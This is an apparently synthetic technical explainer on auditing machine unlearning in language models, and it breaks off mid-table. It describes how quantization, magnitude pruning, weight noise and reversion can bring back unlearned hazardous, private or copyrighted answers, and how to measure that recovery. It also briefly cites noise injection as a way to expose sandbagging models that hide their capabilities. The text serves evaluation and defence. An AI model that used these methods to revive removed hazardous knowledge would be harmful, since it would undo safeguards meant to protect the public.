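# Reviving unlearned answers with weight noise, pruning and interpolation toward the original model

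## How unlearning changes a model and how small weight changes can undo it

Machine unlearning adjusts a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge. In a language model, that knowledge might be a private person's details, the text of a novel still in copyright, or facts that would help someone make a weapon. The reliable way to remove it is to retrain the model from scratch without the relevant data, but for a large model this costs too much to do on request. Unlearning methods therefore start from the finished model and change it a little. Afterwards the model no longer gives the unlearned answers, but they sometimes return when someone changes its weights slightly, without teaching it anything.

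A language model computes how probable each possible next word is, given the text so far. It does this using its weights, billions of numbers that training has adjusted to make the training text more probable. Changing an answer requires changing weights that many other answers also depend on, because the model has no separate list of facts from which an engineer could delete one.

An unlearning task involves two bodies of text. Unlearning should remove the influence of the forget set and preserve that of the retain set. The original model, with weights $\theta_o$, is the model before unlearning, which still answers questions on the forget set. An unlearning method turns it into the unlearned model, with weights $\theta_u$. When retraining is feasible, developers also train a model without the forget set, called the retrained model, to show how a model behaves if it never learned the material.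 Papers also call the original model the initial, reference or target model, and the retrained model the retain model. Utility means performance on whatever the model is supposed to keep.

Unlearning turns the original model's weights, $\theta_o$, into the unlearned model's weights, $\theta_u$. The weight change, $\Delta = \theta_u - \theta_o$, has one entry for each weight. It is all that unlearning changed, so any forgetting comes from $\Delta$.

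### Four methods and three benchmarks

Most unlearning methods minimise the sum of two losses, one that falls as the model forgets and one that rises if it gets worse on the retain set. They differ mainly in the forgetting loss.

Gradient difference (GradDiff) trains normally on the retain set and in reverse on the forget set, minimising $-L(\text{forget}) + L(\text{retain})$, where $L$ is the usual prediction loss. The forget term has no lower bound, so the optimiser can keep lowering it long after the model has stopped giving an answer. When Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) used the forget term alone in *Negative Preference Optimization*, utility quickly dropped to zero and the model produced gibberish.

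Their own method, NPO, treats each forget-set answer as one the model should disprefer. Write $\rho$ for the answer's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the original. The loss is then

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log(1 + \rho^{\beta})\big]$$

where $\beta$ is a positive constant and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over the forget set. The loss cannot go below zero, and the push on an example fades as its answer becomes improbable relative to the original model. In a simple logistic model, Zhang, Lin and colleagues proved that the distance from the starting weights grows with the logarithm of the number of steps under NPO, and in proportion to the number of steps under reversed training.

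SimNPO drops the comparison with the original model and divides the answer's log-probability by its length. *Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) argues that the comparison makes NPO keep pushing down answers the original model had barely memorised, and so do less to remove those it had memorised well. Dropping the comparison may lead to a larger weight change. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports that SimNPO, which has no term controlling deviation from the original model, often veers away from it and loses a good deal of utility even with a retain loss.

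RMU works on activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes before its output. On forget-set text, it pushes one layer's activations toward a fixed random vector, which makes them hard for later layers to use. It also keeps that layer's activations near their original values on retain-set text. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) updated only that layer and the two before it, so $\Delta$ is exactly zero everywhere else.

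Researchers mostly compare unlearning methods on three benchmarks. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. They fine-tuned models on all of this data and set the task of forgetting 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the authors are fictional, a model can only have learned about them from the fine-tuning data, and retraining a model takes little compute. On ROUGE, which measures word overlap with the true answer, Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 before this fine-tuning and 0.98 after it. A model that has never seen the authors still scores well above zero, presumably because the questions and answers share so much wording.

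*MUSE* (Shi, Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tests unlearning on real text, using BBC news articles for one task and the Harry Potter novels for another. The retain set for the novels is pages from a fan wiki. *MUSE* scores unlearned models on six criteria. The two that matter most here are whether the model continues a passage word for word from its opening and whether it answers questions about the content. The other four cover privacy leakage, utility, large forget sets and repeated requests.

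WMDP is a test of hazardous knowledge. The published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security, each with four options, so guessing scores 25%. Unlearning with RMU lowered the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr's score on the biosecurity questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, while its score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. Unlike with TOFU and MUSE, the model learned the material in its ordinary training. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, consider this an advantage because the fine-tuning that TOFU and MUSE require damages general ability before unlearning begins. The drawback for testers is that producing a true retrained model would require a whole new pretraining run.

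### What quantization brought back

This line of work began with a result about quantization, a routine engineering step that stores each weight in fewer bits so that a model fits on smaller hardware. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) took models unlearned on MUSE with reversed training or NPO, with and without a term protecting utility, and rounded their weights to 8 or 4 bits. Methods with the utility term kept on average 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantization.

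The original model scored 99.8 on word-for-word recall of the Harry Potter text. Reversed training, with a term keeping the model's predictions on the retain set close to the original's, cut this to 13.0, and 4-bit rounding brought it back to 75.6. Zhang, Wang and colleagues report this as a rise from 13% to about 89%, but the 89% fits only if the ceiling is the original model's score after the same rounding, 85.3. If the ceiling is the full-precision score, the natural measure is the recovery fraction, which is the perturbed score minus the unlearned score, divided by the original score minus the unlearned score, all on the forget set. Here that is 62.6 / 86.8, or 72%.

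The same rounding barely changed the retrained model's score, from 14.3 to 13.6, so rounding does not produce Harry Potter text in a model that never read it. Rounding to 8 bits brought back almost none of the forgotten text in the unlearned models. Reversed training without a utility constraint scored zero on the forget set before and after rounding, but it also scored zero on the retain set, so it had broken the model rather than made it forget selectively. NPO without a constraint also scored zero on the retain set of the news task, but 4-bit rounding raised that score to 27.9 and brought back part of the forgotten text, so the rounding partly repaired the model.

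Zhang, Wang and colleagues propose that the weight change is small enough for rounding to erase it. To protect utility, unlearning runs use low learning rates (at most $10^{-5}$ in MUSE, against $3 \times 10^{-4}$ in the training of Llama3-8B), and the retain loss further discourages large changes. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 200. Four-bit rounding then has steps of 25, and every weight between −12.5 and 12.5 becomes zero. If unlearning has moved a weight from 3 to 5, it rounds to zero in both the original and the unlearned model. Eight-bit rounding has steps of about 1.6 and keeps the two values distinct, which fits the finding that unlearning survived 8-bit rounding. A weight near the edge of a step can still round to a different value after a tiny change, so rounding removes most of $\Delta$ but not all of it.

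### Removed or suppressed

An unlearned model's failure to answer has two possible explanations. The removal hypothesis is that the weights no longer contain the information needed to produce the answer. The suppression hypothesis is that they still do, and $\Delta$ only keeps that information from reaching the output. The difference matters to developers who release weights publicly, because other people will modify those weights in ways the developers do not control.

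If rounding maps the original and the unlearned model to nearly the same weights, then the 4-bit unlearned model is roughly the 4-bit original model and would answer regardless of what $\Delta$ did. Answers that return after quantization therefore show that $\Delta$ was small, but they are weaker evidence that the unrounded model still contained the answers.

Li and colleagues tested whether RMU removes information or only masks it, using linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict the correct option from a model's activations. They trained the probes on half of the WMDP questions for biosecurity and cybersecurity and tested them on the other half. Accuracy was only slightly better than chance at every layer, so they concluded that RMU does more than mask the information. A failed linear probe is fairly weak evidence of removal, however, because information can be present in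 a form that a linear probe cannot detect.

*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) tests a steering vector, a fixed direction added to a model's activations while it runs. To keep the forgotten facts out of the vector, the researchers built it using a substitute forget set made by shuffling authors from the retain set. The vector still recovered forgotten information, and random vectors of the same size recovered much less. If the vector did not contain the facts, the model must have. A milder form of suppression can look like forgetting because of how answers are scored. Maini and colleagues point out that a model may start to answer wrongly when it always picks the most likely next word, even though the true answer is as probable as before.

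Even if the suppression account is right, answers could return in two ways. The erasure could be so shallow that any small disturbance breaks it, or further training could happen to push the weights back the way they came. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) examines both possibilities in networks that recover an erased concept during further training on unrelated data. The weights' movement during recovery was consistently parallel to their movement during erasure, which is evidence against random drift as the main cause. This result concerns relearning, the recovery of forgotten material through more training, and leaves open what a disturbance without training would do.

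### Three ways to disturb the weights

A perturbation is a change to the unlearned weights made without training on any data. Quantization qualifies, but it comes in a few fixed grades. Three other perturbations have a strength, or dose, that a tester can turn up gradually:

- Gaussian noise: $\theta_u + \varepsilon$, where each entry of $\varepsilon$ is an independent random draw from $N(0, \sigma^2)$. The dose is the standard deviation $\sigma$.
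- Magnitude pruning: $\theta_u$ with its smallest entries, ignoring sign, set to zero. The dose is the sparsity $s$, the share of weights that become zero.
- Reversion: $\theta_u + r(\theta_o - \theta_u)$, which is the same as $\theta_u - r\Delta$. The dose $r$ runs from 0 at the unlearned model to 1 at the original.

(Some papers count the last one from the other end. Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, write $(1-t)\theta_o + t\theta_u$, so their $t$ is $1 - r$.)

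Of these three weight changes, pruning is the one people make for reasons unrelated to unlearning. Someone who wants a smaller or faster model zeroes the weights that seem to matter least, and may not know the model has undergone unlearning. *Sparsity-Aware Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) shows a Llama-3.1-8B model that declined to answer a question after unlearning, then answered it after pruning. How often this happens is disputed. Of two small projects posted on LessWrong, *reversing unlearning with compression techniques* reports that routine pruning brought answers back without reducing the model's utility, while *does routine compression undo llm unlearning a short project* found little reversal in a smaller model.

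Reversion happens by accident when people merge models by averaging the weights of several that share an ancestor. Averaging the unlearned model with the original is reversion at $r = 0.5$. Averaging it with another fine-tuned descendant of the original, whose weight change is $\Delta'$, gives $\theta_o + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta'$, which also removes half of the unlearning change but adds half of an unrelated one. Reversion makes little sense as a deliberate attack, because anyone who holds the original weights already has the answers. An auditor who holds both models can use it to find out how much of $\Delta$ is needed for the forgetting. Complete reversion restores everything by construction, so only the recovery under partial reversion is informative.

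Weight noise is mostly a tool for auditors. It requires no access to the original model and contains no information about that model's weights, so it is a natural test of whether any small disturbance will break the forgetting. It also damages the network's other abilities. In *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026), the smallest tested $\sigma$ that lowered an image classifier's accuracy by at least ten points was 0.001 for one network and 0.02 for another, so a noise level that one model tolerates can badly damage another. A forget-set score at a single noise level is therefore hard to interpret by itself. The usual remedy is a dose-response curve, which plots both forget-set recovery and general ability against the noise level.

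## Setting up a perturbation test: reference models, measures and controls

Before drawing a dose-response curve, a tester has to decide what to compare the perturbed model with, how to score it and which doses to try. The procedure runs in this order:

1. Score the original model and the retrained model on the forget set. The original's score is the ceiling and the retrained model's is the floor.
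2. Choose a measure for the forget set.
3. Choose a measure of utility, and a level below which a result will not count.
4. Choose the doses, with finer steps where the curve bends.
5. Apply the same doses to the original and retrained models as controls.

### The recovery fraction and what it leaves out

In symbols, with $m$ for the score on the forget set and $\theta_d$ for the unlearned weights after a perturbation of dose $d$, the recovery fraction is

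$$\text{recovery}(d) = \frac{m(\theta_d) - m(\theta_u)}{m(\theta_o) - m(\theta_u)}$$

A small compression project on TOFU unlearned a one-billion-weight Llama model with NPO and measured the probability of the correct answer. The original model scored 0.881, the unlearned model 0.209, and the unlearned model after 4-bit rounding 0.353. Rounding therefore recovered 0.144 of the 0.672 lost in unlearning, or about 21%.

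The retrained model's score, 0.116, does not enter this calculation, so the fraction misleads when the unlearned model starts well above or below it. Here it started above, with some of the knowledge still showing. A second figure, the excess over the retrained model, takes this into account:

$$\text{excess}(d) = \frac{m(\theta_d) - m(\theta_{\text{retrained}})}{m(\theta_o) - m(\theta_{\text{retrained}})}$$

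The excess is 12% for the unlearned model and 31% after rounding. The recovery fraction of 21% does not show, on its own, that unlearning had left an eighth of the gap in place. It is even more misleading when unlearning barely worked. If the unlearned model had scored 0.80, the denominator of the recovery fraction would be 0.081, and a random change of 0.02 in the score would look like 25% recovery.

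Another model in the same project, trained to prefer "I don't know" to the true answer, scored 0.017, well below the retrained model. A perturbation that raised its score to 0.116 would count as 11% recovery, even though the model would then score no better than one that had never seen the fictional authors. Excess describes this result better, because it would rise from −13% to zero.

Unlearning often overshoots like this. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on TOFU using a combined score that is higher when a model shows less memorization. The retrained model scored 0.31 and SimNPO 0.32, but GradDiff scored 0.97. So a tester should report the raw scores of all three models, with the excess beside the recovery fraction.

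WMDP has no retrained model, so the 25% guessing rate can serve as the floor for multiple-choice questions, but freely written answers have no obvious comparable floor.

### Choosing a forget-set measure

The probability of the correct answer is the most sensitive choice. The tester feeds the model the question and the true answer, and records the probability the model gives to each token (a word or part of a word) given the true tokens before it. For an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens to a question $x$, the score is the geometric mean

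$$\exp\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big)$$

This score can rise a lot without the model writing out a forgotten fact. Suppose an answer has ten tokens. Eight are stock phrasing such as "The author's full name is", each with probability 0.9, and two are the name, each with probability 0.001. The score is 0.23. If a perturbation raises the two name tokens to 0.01, the score becomes 0.37, a rise about as large as in the worked example. But a model that always picks the most likely next token will still write some other name. During scoring, the model is also given the correct beginning of the name, which it would not have produced by itself. In the small project, 20 answers read from the rounded model contained none of the forgotten names, book titles or awards.

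The stock phrasing also causes trouble, because a model can become more confident about it while the probability of the name stays the same. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) avoid this in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* by scoring only the tokens that carry the fact. Another remedy is the Truth Ratio, which compares the probability $p_c$ of a correct answer with the probability $p_w$ of a wrong answer of similar form. Dorna and colleagues use the version $p_c/(p_c + p_w)$. A perturbation that makes the model more or less confident about everything tends to move both probabilities in the same direction, so much of that effect cancels out in the ratio.

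Multiple-choice accuracy is easy to compute and has a known guessing rate, but it is coarse. A model can also score near 25% because it avoids the options. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) gave a Zephyr model unlearned with NPO a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", which it chose more than 90% of the time. The model wrote gibberish when asked for free answers. If a perturbation raised such a model's accuracy, part of the gain might come from the model becoming able to pick a letter again. Accuracy can also understate what a model knows, as when it chooses the wrong letter but reveals the hazardous knowledge in its explanation.

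For copyrighted text, verbatim overlap is the natural measure, since reproducing the text is the harm. Overlap suits TOFU less well, because an answer can have a high ROUGE score even when the few words that matter are wrong. A stricter measure is extraction strength, $1 - k/T$, where $k$ is the number of true answer tokens the tester must supply before the model completes the rest exactly, and $T$ is the total number of tokens in the answer. A model that needs three tokens of a ten-token answer scores 0.7.

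Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, recommend extraction strength after testing how well several measures preserved their ranking of unlearned models under jailbreak prompts, relearning and other stresses. Dorna and colleagues also rank it first overall. However, *Learning What to Forget* (2026) points out that an answer with only one wrong name near the end can get the same extraction strength score as an answer that is wrong from the first token. This matters for perturbed models because noise or pruning can easily flip one late token, and the score would then fall to almost zero even though nearly all of the answer was right.

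Freely generated answers are closest to what a user would see. They need grading by meaning, either by a model that judges whether the answer implies the true one or by a language model acting as examiner. They also depend on how the tester draws them, since repeated sampling brings out answers that the model would give only one time in fifty. Reisizadeh and colleagues drew 200 answers per TOFU question and estimated the expected best score among $k$ of them:

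| Model | 1 answer | Best of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.886 |
| Unlearned with NPO | 0.206 | 0.745 |
| Retrained | 0.169 | 0.622 |

The rise from 0.206 to 0.745 looks dramatic, but the retrained model rises almost as much, presumably because 128 guesses at a genre or a birthplace will often include the right one. Measured as excess over the retrained model, the NPO model goes from 31% to 47%. Sampling did uncover extra knowledge, but far less than the raw scores suggest. (Taking the best of many random noise draws inflates recovery in a similar way.)

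For most tests, it makes sense to measure both the probability of the tokens that carry the fact and the model's freely generated answers, graded by meaning. The probability shows the perturbation strength at which an effect begins, and the answers show whether anyone could get the fact out of the model.

### Utility, doses and control models

TOFU's utility score is the harmonic mean of nine numbers: probability, ROUGE and Truth Ratio, each measured on the retain set, on real authors and on general world facts. The harmonic mean falls sharply if any one of them collapses, which is useful here because a perturbation can ruin one ability and spare the others. With eight scores at 0.6 and one at 0.05, the ordinary average is 0.54 and the harmonic mean is 0.27. The measure should also include material the unlearning run did not train on. Zhang and colleagues warn in their quantization study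 that heavy training on the retain set can bias a model toward that set at the expense of other tasks.

The usual cut-off is a 20% loss of utility relative to the original model. Dorna and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both use it to choose which unlearned models to study. In a perturbation test, the cut-off has to be applied again at every dose, since a model can pass before the perturbation and fail after it. The small compression project discarded a result only when utility dropped to 0.01 or less, which would let through a model that had lost nearly all its utility.

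Comparing two unlearned models is also harder if one has lost more utility than the other before the test begins. Wang and colleagues mix each model's weights with the original's until the two perform equally well on other data. This mixing already moves the models back toward the original, so a tester who does it should treat the mixed models as the starting point and report how much original weight each contains.

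The dose range ends where the perturbed original model's utility falls below the cut-off, because higher doses give no information about unlearning. A coarse first pass might double the noise level at each step, or raise sparsity and reversion in steps of 0.1. The tester then adds doses wherever recovery or utility changes quickly. The small project found its highest recovery under pruning only after adding two sparsity levels to its original grid. For noise, all three models should get the same random draws, and the curve should show the average over several draws.

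The perturbed original also shows how far the ceiling has moved. On the MUSE news task, Zhang and colleagues found that 4-bit rounding cut the original model's word-for-word recall of the forget set from 58.4 to 34.2, a fall of 41%. Utility fell by only 13%, from 55.2 to 48.2, which is well within the usual cut-off. A hypothetical unlearned model that scored 20 on recall before rounding and 34.2 after it would have a recovery fraction of only 37% against the fixed ceiling. Yet it would match the rounded original exactly, so on this measure rounding would have completely undone the unlearning. The tester should therefore calculate recovery against both the perturbed and the fixed ceiling.

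The perturbed retrained model is a control for false signs of recovery. If its forget-set score rises at some dose, the perturbation is raising scores without restoring knowledge, so an equal rise in the unlearned model at that dose is not evidence of recovery.

Reversion needs a different control, because moving the original model toward itself changes nothing. The tester can instead move the retrained model toward the original, if both were trained from the same base model. Some answers will appear in the retrained model because the original's weights contain them. There is reason to think the unlearned model still held the answers only if they return sooner in it than they appear in the retrained model.

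### Recovery or destruction

The clearest sign of recovery is a forget-set score that rises while utility holds steady and the retrained control's score stays flat. If utility falls and the forget-set score stays flat or falls too, the perturbation is damaging the model, and the test doesn't show whether the forgetting would have survived a weaker perturbation.

A broken model is easy to mistake for a robust one, because a model that can barely answer anything will not reveal forgotten answers under attack. *Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) compared ten unlearning methods for models that handle images and text. Reversed training had the highest robustness score, 0.881, but it left the model with a utility of 0.066, against 0.421 for the original.

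Damage to the model can also look like recovery of the answer. If unlearning has pushed the true answer's probability almost to zero, a perturbation that makes the model less certain of everything may raise that probability. The probabilities of wrong answers of the same form will then rise too, so it is worth recording the Truth Ratio. Reading some of the output also helps reveal damage, and Dorna and colleagues include a classifier that detects gibberish.

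Formulas for stability can hide destruction altogether. To judge whether a measure holds steady under quantization, Dorna and colleagues divide its value before rounding by its value after, and cap the result at 1. A score that goes from 0.209 to 0.353 gets 0.59, but one that falls from 0.353 to 0.209 gets a perfect 1. Lee and colleagues replace this with

$$Q = 1 - \frac{|m' - m|}{|m'| + |m|}$$

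where $m$ and $m'$ are the values before and after. This gives 0.74 in both directions.

### The activation-patching study

Lee and colleagues used that formula to compare 20 measures on 150 unlearned models. The models were versions of the one-billion-weight Llama-3.2 trained to forget a tenth of TOFU, using eight unlearning methods at many settings. The stresses were 4-bit compression and one pass of relearning on the forget set. For each measure, the study included only models that kept at least 80% of the original's utility and counted as unlearned by that measure. It classed models whose scores rose after compression as recovered and those whose scores fell as destroyed.

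The researchers also introduced the Unlearning Depth Score, which uses activation patching: copying the activations at one layer of one model into another model while it processes the same text. They first copy from the retrained model into the original, one layer at a time, and record how far the log-probability of the fact drops. A large drop marks a layer where the original holds knowledge that the retrained model lacks. They then repeat this with the unlearned model as the source. If the drop is just as large, the unlearned model has lost the knowledge at that layer. If there is no drop, the original can still recover the fact from the unlearned model's activations. The score is the ratio of the second drop to the first, limited to between 0 and 1 and averaged across layers, with more weight on the layers that matter most. A score of 0 means the knowledge is intact, and 1 means it has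 been erased to the retrained model's level.

The test of whether each measure detects knowledge used 30 models trained with the forget set and 30 trained without it. In the table, separation is the probability that the measure ranks a random model from the first group above a random model from the second, so 0.5 is chance level. Stability is the average $Q$ after compression.

| Measure | Separation | Stability |
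|---|---|---|
| Unlearning Depth Score | 0.971 | 0.968 |
| Truth Ratio | 0.947 | 0.996 |
| Extraction strength | 0.891 | 0.970 |
| Probability | 0.816 | 0.924 |
| ROUGE | 0.722 | 0.934 |
| Similarity of activations (CKA) | 0.648 | 0.997 |
| Sensitivity of weights (Fisher) | 0.712 | 0.583 |

A measure that stays stable under compression is of little use if it cannot distinguish models that have the knowledge from models that don't. CKA, which compares the overall geometry of two models' activations, was the most stable measure under compression but the worst at detecting knowledge. A good measure should also change when rounding undoes part of the unlearning, so not every change is a fault in the measure.

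The utility filter did not prevent compression from damaging models. When Lee and colleagues used only this filter, extraction strength and ROUGE still fell in many models. They attribute such drops in ROUGE to poorer generation, which can happen regardless of what the model knows.

The depth score avoids part of this problem because it uses the undamaged original model for the readout. In one case, measured erasure was 0.80 with the logit lens, which decodes each layer directly through the original's output layer, but 0.21 with patching. In one model trained to say "I don't know", the depth score was 0.62 for yes/no questions and below 0.05 for all other questions, including those about names and titles, so an average over the forget set can hide large differences between question types.

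The score is capped at 1, so it cannot distinguish excessive unlearning from perfect unlearning. Lee and colleagues tested its stability only on TOFU, and not under noise, pruning or reversion. Other measures may work better in other settings. For the image-and-text models, Chen and colleagues found that two word-overlap measures, BLEU and ROUGE-L, performed best overall.

### What to record at each dose

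| Record | For which models | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Dose, and the random seed for noise | All three | Lets others repeat the test |
| Raw forget-set score | All three | Shows whether the ceiling or floor has moved |
| Recovery fraction, against fixed and perturbed ceilings | Unlearned | Shows how much of the forgetting the dose undid |
| Excess over the retrained model | Unlearned | Corrects for a high or low starting score |
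| Utility, as a share of the unperturbed original's | All three | Decides whether the result counts |
| Truth Ratio | Unlearned, retrained | Separates recovery from a general loss of confidence |
| Free answers graded by meaning, by question type | All three | Shows whether the forgotten facts actually appear |

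## Adding Gaussian noise to the weights

Random noise is the simplest of the three perturbations to apply, but it has the least direct evidence behind it. A search of preprints found no study that adds noise to the weights of an unlearned language model and reports how many forgotten answers return at each noise level. Predictions about its effect therefore have to come from the geometry of random directions and from experiments on other models, mainly ones that hide abilities they still have.

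### Running the test

For each draw of noise, the tester adds it to the chosen weights, scores the model and then restores the old weights.

Published tests differ in which weights they perturb. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024) perturbed every parameter in some experiments and only the linear layers in others. *Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) perturbed only the MLP (feed-forward) weights. Adding noise to all the attention and MLP matrices is a reasonable default. For RMU, which changes only a few matrices, a second run with noise in those matrices alone is worth doing, because noise elsewhere reduces utility without perturbing any weight that unlearning changed.

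A single $\sigma$ for the whole model treats its matrices unequally. If the typical weight is 0.02 in one matrix and 0.005 in another, $\sigma = 0.001$ is a 5% disturbance in the first and a 20% disturbance in the second. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) scales the noise to each weight matrix $W$ instead:

$$\tilde{W} = W + \gamma\,\|W\|_F\,\frac{Z}{\|Z\|_F}$$

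Here $Z$ is a matrix of independent standard normal draws, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The effective $\sigma$ in each matrix is $\gamma$ times the root-mean-square of its weights. In that study, $\gamma$ ranges from 0.009 to 0.025.

Scaling noise to the size of the weights makes models easier to compare, but some models are still more sensitive than others. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* reports an experiment that flipped the signs of random first-layer weights in five image classifiers, with a total change of at most 2% of the weights' norm. Accuracy fell by 12% in the least sensitive network and 82% in the most sensitive.

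For an unlearned model, another natural unit is the dose at which the noise is as long as the weight change $\Delta$. Noise on $d$ weights has a length very close to $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, so this dose is $\|\Delta\|/\sqrt{d}$. When Chen, Hsieh and colleagues used NPO to make a Llama model with about 1.2 billion weights forget a tenth of TOFU, $\Delta$ had a length of 1.07, so the matching $\sigma$ is only 0.00003. RMU concentrated its change to Zephyr-7B in one matrix in each of three layers, or about 176 million weights. That change had a length of 4.7, so the same formula gives 0.00035 per weight.

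Rounding can erase noise this small when the weights are stored. Many models keep their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring values around 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. With $\sigma = 0.00003$, roughly 96% of draws would leave such a weight unchanged after rounding. The tester should therefore add the noise and run the model in 32-bit precision.

Nine noise levels, doubling from 0.00003 to 0.0077, are enough for a first pass. The tester can draw fresh noise at each level, as Tice and colleagues did, or scale a single draw across all levels, as Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) did in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*. Scaling a single draw gives a smoother curve because all the points lie along one line through weight space. With either method, the number of draws determines how small an effect the tester can detect. If recovery varies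 between draws with a standard deviation of 0.05, the standard error of the average is 0.022 with five draws and 0.011 with twenty.

### Why noise does not retrace the weight change

Let $u$ be the direction that leads straight from the unlearned model back to the original, $u = -\Delta/\|\Delta\|$. The part of the noise that lies along $u$ is a sum of independent normal draws, weighted by the entries of $u$. The squares of those entries add up to one, so this part is itself a normal draw with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, however many weights the model has. The whole noise vector has length $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. Dividing one by the other gives the typical cosine between the noise and the path back:

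$$|\cos(\varepsilon, u)| \approx \frac{\sigma}{\sigma\sqrt{d}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}$$

In a model with 8 billion weights, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 89,000, so the cosine between the noise and the direction toward the original model is typically about 0.00001 in magnitude. Half of all draws point slightly away from the original model. Even a cosine of 0.0001 would be about nine standard deviations above the mean.

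Undoing a tenth of the NPO model's weight change would take a step of 0.107 along $u$. Noise with $\sigma = 0.001$ typically moves the weights by only 0.001 in that direction, so a step that large would be 107 standard deviations from the mean. With $\sigma = 0.01$, it would still be 11 standard deviations away.

If a tester adds the same noise to the original and the unlearned model, their weights still differ by exactly $\Delta$, whereas rounding removes most of $\Delta$. Recovery after 4-bit rounding is therefore no reason to expect recovery under noise of the same size. Noise can disrupt the effect of $\Delta$ but cannot remove it, and it also disrupts everything else the weights do.

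An experiment by Chen, Hsieh and colleagues shows that even a large change to the weights can have little effect on accuracy if its direction is random. They added noise to the original Qwen2.5-14B, which had not undergone unlearning. At $\sigma = 0.004$, the noise moved the weights 15 times as far as RMU had moved them in the same model (404 against 26.3). Accuracy on the WMDP cybersecurity questions fell from 58.3% to 56.2% with the noise, compared with 47.9% after RMU.

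Training, by contrast, moves the weights in a direction that reduces the loss. To a first approximation, in a model with $d$ weights, a step along the slope of the loss changes the loss $\sqrt{d}$ times as much as a typical random step of the same length, or 89,000 times as much in the 8-billion-weight model. This is why relearning can bring back answers that noise leaves hidden. Chen, Wei and colleagues found the same contrast when they studied damage instead of recovery. Steps in random directions left a model's abilities intact over a wide range of sizes, but a direction chosen to do the most harm destroyed all of them at the smallest step tested.

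### When noise helps on average

Noise could still revive answers without going back along $\Delta$, if disturbing the unlearned weights in any direction tended to help. Whether it does depends on the curvature of the forget loss $L$, the average of $-\log p$ over the true answers on the forget set. Recovery means that $L$ falls. For small noise,

$$L(\theta_u + \varepsilon) \approx L(\theta_u) + g\cdot\varepsilon + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon^{\top} H \varepsilon$$

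The gradient $g$ is the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. The Hessian $H$ is a table with a row and a column for every weight, and each entry is the rate at which the slope for one weight changes as another moves. On the diagonal, both are the same weight, so the entry is positive if the loss curves upward around that weight's current value and negative if it curves downward.

Averaging over many draws removes the slope term, because each weight is as likely to move up as down. It also removes the off-diagonal terms, because the draws are independent. Each diagonal entry $H_{ii}$ contributes $\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2 H_{ii}$, so

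$$\mathbb{E}\,[L(\theta_u + \varepsilon)] \approx L(\theta_u) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$$

where the trace, $\mathrm{tr}(H)$, is the sum of the diagonal. Noise lowers the forget loss on average only if the trace is negative, which means that the unlearned model has to sit where the forget loss curves downward overall.

An original model that has memorised the forget set is near a minimum of the forget loss, so noise should raise that loss. Unlearning increases the loss, and a run that goes far enough could end near a maximum, where noise would lower it. The form of the loss makes this less likely, though. For a question with two possible answers, the loss is $\log(1 + e^{-z})$, where $z$ is the model's margin in favour of the true answer, and this function curves upward at every $z$. If $z$ were linear in the weights, the trace of the Hessian could never be negative. A negative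 trace has to come from the curvature of $z$ as a function of the weights, which is possible in a deep network but not guaranteed.

The noise test can settle this for a particular model if the tester plots the average forget loss against $\sigma^2$. The curve starts as a straight line with slope $\mathrm{tr}(H)/2$. A negative slope is evidence of recovery on average, unless the retrained model's slope is also negative.

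Using the loss rather than the probability matters in this plot because noise can raise the average probability of the true answer without lowering its average loss. Suppose the margin is −4, so the true answer has a probability of 0.018 and a loss of 4.02. If noise moves the margin to −2 in half the draws and to −6 in the other half, the average probability more than triples to 0.061, while the average loss rises slightly to 4.06. The probability rises here without any recovery of the forgotten answer. Probability cannot go below zero, so an answer that starts near zero gains more when noise raises the margin than it loses when noise lowers it. The same thing would happen to any improbable answer, including wrong answers and the answers of a retrained model.

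The change in forget loss also varies between draws of the noise. Its slope term has a standard deviation of $\sigma\|g\|$, which could be large if the unlearned model is at a point where the forget loss is steep. When the noise is small, about half of the draws will lower the loss a little. The other draws cancel these reductions in the average, but the best draw still has a lower loss.

### How much noise an ordinary model tolerates

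The expansion holds only for small amounts of noise. Chen, Wei and colleagues tested larger amounts by moving the weights of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and a Mistral model of similar size in random directions and measuring general knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety. Scores stayed almost constant up to some distance and then collapsed, a shape they call a basin. Coding had a narrower basin than general knowledge in the Llama and Qwen models, and safety had a narrower one in the Mistral model. Basins widen as models grow, and the scores of a Qwen model with half a billion weights declined smoothly.

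| Model | $\sigma$ | Effect |
|---|---|---|
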